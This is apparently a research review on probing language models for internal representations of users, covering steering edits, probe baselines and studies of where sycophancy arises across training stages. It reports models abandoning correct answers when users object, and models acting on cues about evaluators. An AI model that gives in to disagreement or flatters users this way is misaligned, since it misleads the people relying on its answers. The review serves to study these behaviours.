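In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked directly for information about users in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model tuned for conversation. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was, for example, a child or an older adult. They then trained linear probes to recover the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

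The researchers also changed these attributes by adding a probe's weights to the activations, much as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. For each attribute, the model answered 30 questions twice, with the activations pushed in opposite directions, such as towards an adolescent and then towards an older adult. GPT-4 then judged which answer came from which setting. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions when the probes had been trained on the activations that the model uses to write its reply. It was right for 80% to 93% with the probes that read the attributes most accurately, so the best probes for reading were not the best for editing.

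Some effects were hard to foresee. The model normally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set its record of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. In a study with 19 people, the probes identified age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time after six turns. One man received suggestions for dresses, and the probe showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The model's behavior can therefore match its record of the user even when that record is wrong.

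Probe scores alone are weaker evidence here than they appear, because the conversations themselves reveal much about the user. The researchers had told the models that wrote them to make the user's attributes show, and GPT-4, reading only the conversations, agreed with the assigned age group, gender or socioeconomic status in 88% to 95% of cases. Chen and colleagues argued that the probes detect more than the wording, because they became more accurate in later layers. A better test would compare the probes with predictions from the text alone, as Bush and colleagues did with the raw board in Sokoban. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) made such comparisons for four influential claims about language models, including that they represent their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others.

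Garg, an independent researcher, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the fact, and the *ceiling* is how well the full input can predict it. If each score is the share of variance explained, the probe recovers the fraction

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

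of what there is to find beyond the simple inputs. With a ceiling of 0.8, a probe score of 0.6 gives $U = 0.71$ if the floor is 0.1, but only 0.20 if the floor is 0.55. In the second case, most of the probe's success requires no computation by the network.

A high baseline for probe accuracy would not affect the editing experiments, which show that the directions found by the probes influence the answers. But Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of probe and did not compare their edits with random ones. An edit towards "older adult" might simply make the model write about topics associated with old age, without changing any record of who the user is. The flight to Hawaii is harder to explain this way, because the edit changed a factual claim about a subject the user had raised.

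*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) strengthens the causal evidence. It takes its labels from the language model itself instead of from human annotators, and learns a compact representation of the user that researchers can read and edit. Across several model families, edits to this representation had much stronger effects than comparable edits to the activations. Changing the intention that a model attributed to the user changed whether it refused a request with the same wording.

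An inferred intention is closer to a model of a person than an inferred age or gender, which doesn't describe what the person believes, wants or feels. It still counts only as a state representation, because neither study tested whether the network can predict how a user's intention or trust would change after each possible answer.

### Whether reward training creates the human model

Because language models already learn about people from text, a representation of the user in a finished chatbot may have nothing to do with its reward. Reward training could create such a representation, make an existing one more accurate, or change only how the model uses it. A comparison of the same network before and after training could separate these possibilities:

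| Effect of reward training | Probe before training | Probe after training | Effect of edits on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the representation | no better than the text | better than the text | appears |
| Sharpens it | better than the text | better still | may grow |
| Only uses it | better than the text | about the same | grows or changes |

Chen and colleagues did not make this comparison in their main experiments, and Williams and colleagues compared only the behaviour of their models. The fullest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, where researchers have long disagreed about the role of reward. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some sycophantic behaviour becomes stronger after RLHF, but the evidence is mostly observational and does not clearly separate the possible causes.

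Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed 13 versions of openly available models through training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on examples of good answers, and *preference optimisation* trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The researchers gave each version multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence suggesting an answer.

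Earlier studies had mostly counted how often a model changed its answer, which mixes up how strongly the suggestion affects it and how sure it was to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two. Let $\hat a$ be the model's original answer and $x$ the suggested one. The model's lead, and the *push* from a suggestion $s$, are

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p(\hat a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

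where $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, while another gives them 90% and 2%. Their leads are 1.1 and 3.8. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, though the suggestion affected both equally.

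Measured this way, deference to a suggestion in the question does not come from reward training. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from someone described as usually wrong, and the later versions ranked sources in the same order. Further training changed the size of these differences and made the models more confident in their answers. The models could therefore already learn from text whom people tend to believe.

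Giving in during a conversation has a different origin. When a user objected to an answer without suggesting another, base models largely kept their answers, but every later version abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. Some of these later versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so reward is not necessary for this behaviour. Examples of polite, accommodating answers may be enough to produce it.

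When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with a disagreement, since a model that was weighing evidence should abandon high-confidence answers less readily. A simple learned response to being contradicted would produce this pattern, and a representation of the user as displeased might too. The researchers measured answer probabilities, which cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

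Other studies disagree about when sycophancy appears. Yao and colleagues cite one in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, and another in which this behaviour increased mainly during preference optimisation. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers present a conversation to a base model, which hasn't been trained to take part in one. The older view that reward training is the main source of sycophancy is too simple, but the newer results don't rule out that reward training makes some kinds worse.

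Yao and colleagues also cite Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who compared networks internally. They found a direction in the activations associated with sycophancy very early in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and the direction remained unchanged in the finished model. This fits the view that later training mostly uses what pretraining provides. However, a direction that makes answers more agreeable does not necessarily represent what the user thinks.

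For language models, then, the evidence favours the view that reward teaches a model to use representations it already has rather than to create new ones. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, too, the original model could detect the cues that the trained one acted on. Neither Williams's group nor Wen's group trained probes for the user's or evaluator's state on the networks before and after training, so the effect of reward on the accuracy of these representations remains unmeasured.

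Using an agent that starts with random weights, like the robot hand, would avoid the problem of pretraining. But none of these researchers has applied the Sokoban methods to such an agent, which would mean probing its memory for a representation of a person's state, editing that representation, and tracing how it forms. They would also need a different task, because the robot hand never observed its evaluators and had almost no evidence of what they believed.
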